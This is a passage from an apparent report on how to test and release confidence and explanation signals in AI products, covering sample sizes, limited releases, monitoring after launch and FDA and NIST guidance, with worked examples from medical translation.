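| Person refused credit: correct the data, contest or reapply | Their own data, but not the model | Changing something that made no difference | Whether changing the stated factor changes the result | How reasonable the explanation sounds | Inferred, partly from credit law |
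| Blind user: trust a detail in a description | Agreement between descriptions, touch, a helper's view | Acting on an invented detail | False claims caught and true claims kept | How reliable the description seems | *Surfacing Variations* for false claims; true claims inferred |
| Developer: what to fix in a model | The effect of changing inputs or retraining | Fixing the wrong cause | Whether removing the stated cause removes the fault | How plausible the cause sounds | Experts' priorities from Liao and colleagues; measure inferred |

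The rows for the credit applicant and the developer have the same kind of main measure because both people need to know what would change the model's output. A developer can test an explanation in minutes, but an applicant would have to wait until their next application, so the lender has to test the explanation before sending it.

Some products have more than one kind of user, so more than one row applies. When a physician hands over translated discharge instructions, the patient becomes the lay reader and can't use the back-translation that helped the physician. Ki and colleagues point out that written explanations for people who read only the translation would have to be in their language, and that the questions and answers would need a different design. A hospital that tested its signals only with physicians would not know whether patients could recognise a bad instruction that the physician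 missed.

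## How much evidence should a release require?

Once a team has chosen a measure, it has to decide how good the result must be before users see the signal. Some people want a fixed threshold; for example, a team might require that fewer than 1% of the answers it labels "high confidence" are wrong, and release nothing until a test supports that claim. Others would release the signal early to a small group, watch how it performs and withdraw it if it fails.

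In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked for comments on this choice in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring after it goes on sale. The discussion paper is not guidance and changes no rules.

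### A fixed bar or a limited release

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) argues for accepting less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. A study before release measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and paying for it can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring continues after the model changes and can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

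The FDA had already accepted part of this argument. Its draft guidance for companies, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), states that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because patients, diseases and users' behaviour change. Medical Device Network (2025) reports that the agency has also said tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in real use.

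The main argument for a fixed standard of evidence is that monitoring finds an error only after someone may have relied on it. Suppose a product gives 10,000 high-confidence answers a week, of which 4% are wrong, and a model update doubles that rate to 8%. Staff check 50 of these answers a week, chosen at random. To have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, they need to check roughly 200, which takes four weeks. By then, users have received about 1,600 more wrong answers than they would have without the update.

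A limited release would greatly reduce the harm. If only 5% of users had the new version and staff checked 50 of its answers a week, they would notice the problem just as quickly, because the speed of detection depends on how many answers they check. By then, users would have received only about 80 extra wrong answers. But if staff had checked the same 200 answers before release, users would have received no extra wrong answers. A limited release is therefore worth the risk only to learn what a test beforehand can't show, such as which questions people actually ask and what they do with the answers.

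In shadow deployment, one of the methods in the FDA's discussion paper, a system runs on real cases while its output stays hidden from the people providing care. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the agency in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) for examples of when this kind of evidence is enough. Shadow deployment could be enough to establish a confidence score's calibration and discrimination on real cases, but it can't show whether the score changes anyone's decision, because nobody sees it.

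Neither spot checks after release nor random tests are good at finding rare errors. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers and produces 500 answers a week, it will make this error about once every 20 weeks. Staff who check a tenth of the answers will probably miss it, as will a random test of a few hundred answers. The team has to look for such errors deliberately, for instance by writing test questions about drugs with similar names.

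Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to approve devices on that basis. According to MedTech Dive, a newer pilot programme goes further and exempts companies from the usual authorisation before release while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

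I think the evidence required should depend mainly on whether users can undo a mistake and whether anyone would notice it. A music app can try out a new explanation on a few thousand listeners, who will skip a song they dislike. A translator for medical instructions should meet a set standard before release, because a patient who misunderstands a dose may be harmed before anyone finds the error.

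### What the evidence costs

Suppose a team expects 4% of its high-confidence answers to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With $p$ as the expected error rate and $d$ as the margin, it needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times0.04\times0.96}{0.02^2}\approx 370$$

answers. All 370 have to come from the high-confidence band, but the team can sort answers by score before anyone labels them, so it needn't pay for labels on the rest. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 1,475.

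About 300 answers in a row without an error are enough to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing $n$ answers in a row without an error would be $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. If one error turns up, the team needs 473 answers in total.

This test is hard to pass, even for a good signal. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. A team with such a signal should plan a larger sample that allows for a few errors, rather than keep drawing new samples until one contains none.

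For a user study, suppose people accept 54% of wrong answers without the signal, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 44%. The number of judgements of wrong answers it needs in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 390$$

This assumes the judgements are independent, as they might be if each person judged one wrong answer. If each person judges $m$ wrong answers and the correlation between those judgements is $\rho$, the team has to multiply the total by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With four wrong answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 624 judgements from 156 people. At the rate Palod and colleagues paid in their exam study, the two groups would cost at most $1,560.

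If a bilingual expert needs three minutes to judge an answer, labeling 370 answers takes 18.5 hours. A product that makes the same claim in ten languages needs a separate sample of that size for each, or 185 hours of expert time in total.

### A release procedure

A hospital that wants to show physicians a "safe" or "check" label beside translated discharge instructions could proceed as follows.

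The first step is to identify the decision and the more serious error. Here, physicians decide whether to give a patient a translation or call an interpreter, and the more serious error is giving the patient a harmful instruction. The lesser error is calling an interpreter unnecessarily, which makes the patient wait.

Next, the hospital sets the thresholds before anyone sees results. It might require that under 1% of the translations labelled "safe" contain a harmful error, and that physicians who see the label withhold more harmful translations than physicians who don't. It should also decide what to do if a result is inconclusive. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to set success criteria in advance, justify them on clinical grounds, and compare the threshold with the less favorable end of the confidence interval, not just the observed rate. If two of 370 "safe" translations were harmful,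 the observed rate would be 0.5%, but the true rate could be close to 2%, so the label would fail the 1% threshold.

The hospital then tests the label offline on its own discharge instructions. The people who judge the translations should not see the label, since it could influence them. The hospital must also count any translation that the software declines to assess. The FDA illustrates the problem with two skin disease apps that use the same diagnostic model. One appears more accurate because it rejects more photos as poor quality, and many of those photos are actually difficult cases. The agency suggests recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as an error. If an app rejects 200 of 1,000 photos and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong, its error rate is 5% on the photos it accepts and 24% in this worst case.

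After that, the hospital breaks the results down by language and user group. An overall error rate of 4% could combine 3% in most languages with 13% in one that accounts for a tenth of the translations. A sample of 370 would contain only about 37 translations into that language. If five were wrong, the true error rate could be from about 6% to 28%. In its draft, the FDA asks for a sample large enough to support a statistical conclusion about a subgroup only when the company makes a claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, it asks for reasonable numbers in each. The hospital should collect more translations in any language where the first results look bad.

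If the label passes, the hospital runs the user study with physicians and the exact display it plans to release. It then combines the two results:

| Offline test | User study | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Decisions improve enough | Show the signal |
| Passes | Decisions don't improve, and people misread the display | Change the display and repeat the study |
| Passes | Decisions don't improve, although people understand the display | Use the score internally, for example to send risky cases to an interpreter |
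| Fails | Not needed | Rebuild the signal or drop it |

If the user study is inconclusive, the hospital should keep the label hidden and collect more data. A team whose users can easily undo a mistake could reasonably go ahead with a limited release instead.

### When to test again

A released product keeps changing. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists some of the parts that can change: the underlying model, the prompts, the way the system retrieves documents, the guardrails and the user interface. A new model may make different mistakes and give different scores, so a correction fitted to the old scores may no longer work. Zhang and colleagues' test with praise and criticism showed that a new prompt can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same.

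A new user group can change the results of both the offline test and the user study, even if the model and display stay the same. Patients may ask about different things than physicians do, which requires a new offline test. They may also accept wrong answers that physicians would reject, which only a new user study would reveal.

A team may not know that its model has changed if another company runs it. Innolitics proposed rerunning the same performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by a cloud provider. The test can't reuse old labels for new answers unless the questions have fixed answers that software can check. But a sudden change in the scores is a good reason to have people label a fresh sample. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA is asking how manufacturers could detect and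 respond to such updates, for instance through contracts and technical controls.

According to National Law Review, the FDA also issued final guidance in August 2025 on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Other teams could similarly write down, before release, which changes require a new offline test and which also require a new user study.

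Monitoring also needs measures that would reveal a failing signal. TAUS, which sells quality estimation for translation, recommends three: the share of errors that the estimator missed and people later caught, how closely its scores match reviewers' decisions, and how often it flags text that people consider acceptable. It also advises teams to notice when staff routinely override or recheck the scores. TAUS would benefit from persuading customers that the estimators bundled with their software are inadequate, and its article gives no data on how often they fail. The three measures are still sensible, and customers could also use them to test TAUS's own product.

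The share of missed errors is the hardest to measure, because reviewers often see only the flagged text. Suppose an estimator flags 200 of 1,000 segments and reviewers find errors in 80 of them. The team then knows that 60% of the flags were false alarms, but not how many errors the estimator missed. If the team also checks 100 random unflagged segments and finds five errors, it can estimate that all 800 unflagged segments contain about 40. That would mean the estimator caught about 80 of 120 errors, or two-thirds.

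The rate at which users override the AI is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the outputs are good or that users have stopped checking them. Comparing users' behaviour at different confidence scores is more useful. If users accept 99% of outputs marked green for high confidence and 98% of those marked red for low confidence, the colours have almost no effect on their decisions. To find out whether users are accepting wrong outputs, the team needs experts to check a random sample of the accepted outputs.

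### Official guidance in late 2026

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the broadest of these documents. It proposes that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should understand them, that they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy), and that the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for and when sufficiently confident (knowledge limits).

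The paper separates explanation accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, from whether the output is right. Its example of knowledge limits is a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it can't find a bird when given a photo of an apple, and that the image is too poor to identify the species when given a blurred photo of a bird.

These principles cover what to measure but not how good the result has to be. Phillips and colleagues review ways to test understanding and explanation accuracy, including deletion tests, but set no thresholds. They don't cover how to evaluate knowledge limits, because they found little work on it. To test these limits, a team could start by measuring the error rate at different levels of coverage, and add inputs the system should refuse, like the apple. Phillips and colleagues also review evidence that people often give inaccurate accounts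 of their own decisions, and even explain choices they never made, so a human expert's explanation is not automatically a good standard for faithfulness.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is more specific. It warns that explanation tools "could also significantly mislead users" if companies don't design and validate them well for those users, and it asks companies to test them. It also asks companies to explain any calibration, justify their sample size, analyze subgroups and, where a person makes the final decision, show how well the person and the device perform together. Companies must choose and justify the thresholds themselves. The draft describes what a monitoring plan should contain, but the FDA generally doesn't require one for devices cleared as equivalent to an existing device.

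The draft is still not in force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising the draft and writing separate guidance on generative AI.

The discussion paper on generative AI has the most detailed list of what to test. According to Innolitics, it proposes ten elements. One covers calibration and knowing when to defer to a clinician. False confidence about disputed or outdated medical information would count as a safety failure. Another element covers communication, including whether the device encourages people to over-rely on it. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency would evaluate the final product as users see it, not the underlying model alone. A company therefore couldn't rely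 on its model supplier's calibration figures. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, and Lenz points out that sample sizes and the basis for acceptance criteria remain open.

Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA's January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions removed a discussion of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, and of decisions that clinicians must make quickly. The agency had considered both when judging whether software merely supports a clinician, one of the conditions for avoiding regulation as a medical device. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) adds that the agency still asks whether the clinician can understand the basis of a recommendation, which gives developers a reason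 to include an explanation. However, a clinician can understand a false explanation, so testing whether clinicians understand an explanation can't replace testing whether it is faithful to the model.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard, and is meant to describe methods that can meet the objectives of different groups, including developers, users and regulators. The March 2025 draft has separate clauses on evaluating, monitoring and re-evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. An annex covers the risk that people read too much into explanations or find them too persuasive. The document is more useful as a catalogue of methods and risks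 than as a standard for release, so a team that follows it must still decide what result would be good enough.

### What companies have published

Some companies have published limited tests of their own signals. Anthropic's hint test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured the faithfulness of reasoning traces that users could see, but not how the traces affected users' decisions. Google's contest results for MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval show how closely these quality estimators agreed with human annotators, but not whether they helped translators or customers.

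Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, measured how people reacted to confidence labels, but the labels were uninformative, so the results can't validate a real confidence score. The model documents that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read contained no calibration figures. Companies may have tested more than they published, but customers can't rely on results they can't see.

Medical devices may become an exception. Most devices that the FDA authorises already need a public summary, and the FDA's draft would add details about the AI, such as the size and source of the test data, how the people in the data compare with the intended patients, the statistical confidence of the predictions and how the company will update the model. For a signal that users see, a useful summary would also give the error rate and number of answers in each confidence band, the version of the model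 and the results of any user study. A hospital could then check whether the company had tested the version it was buying, and whether it had done so on patients and staff like the hospital's own.
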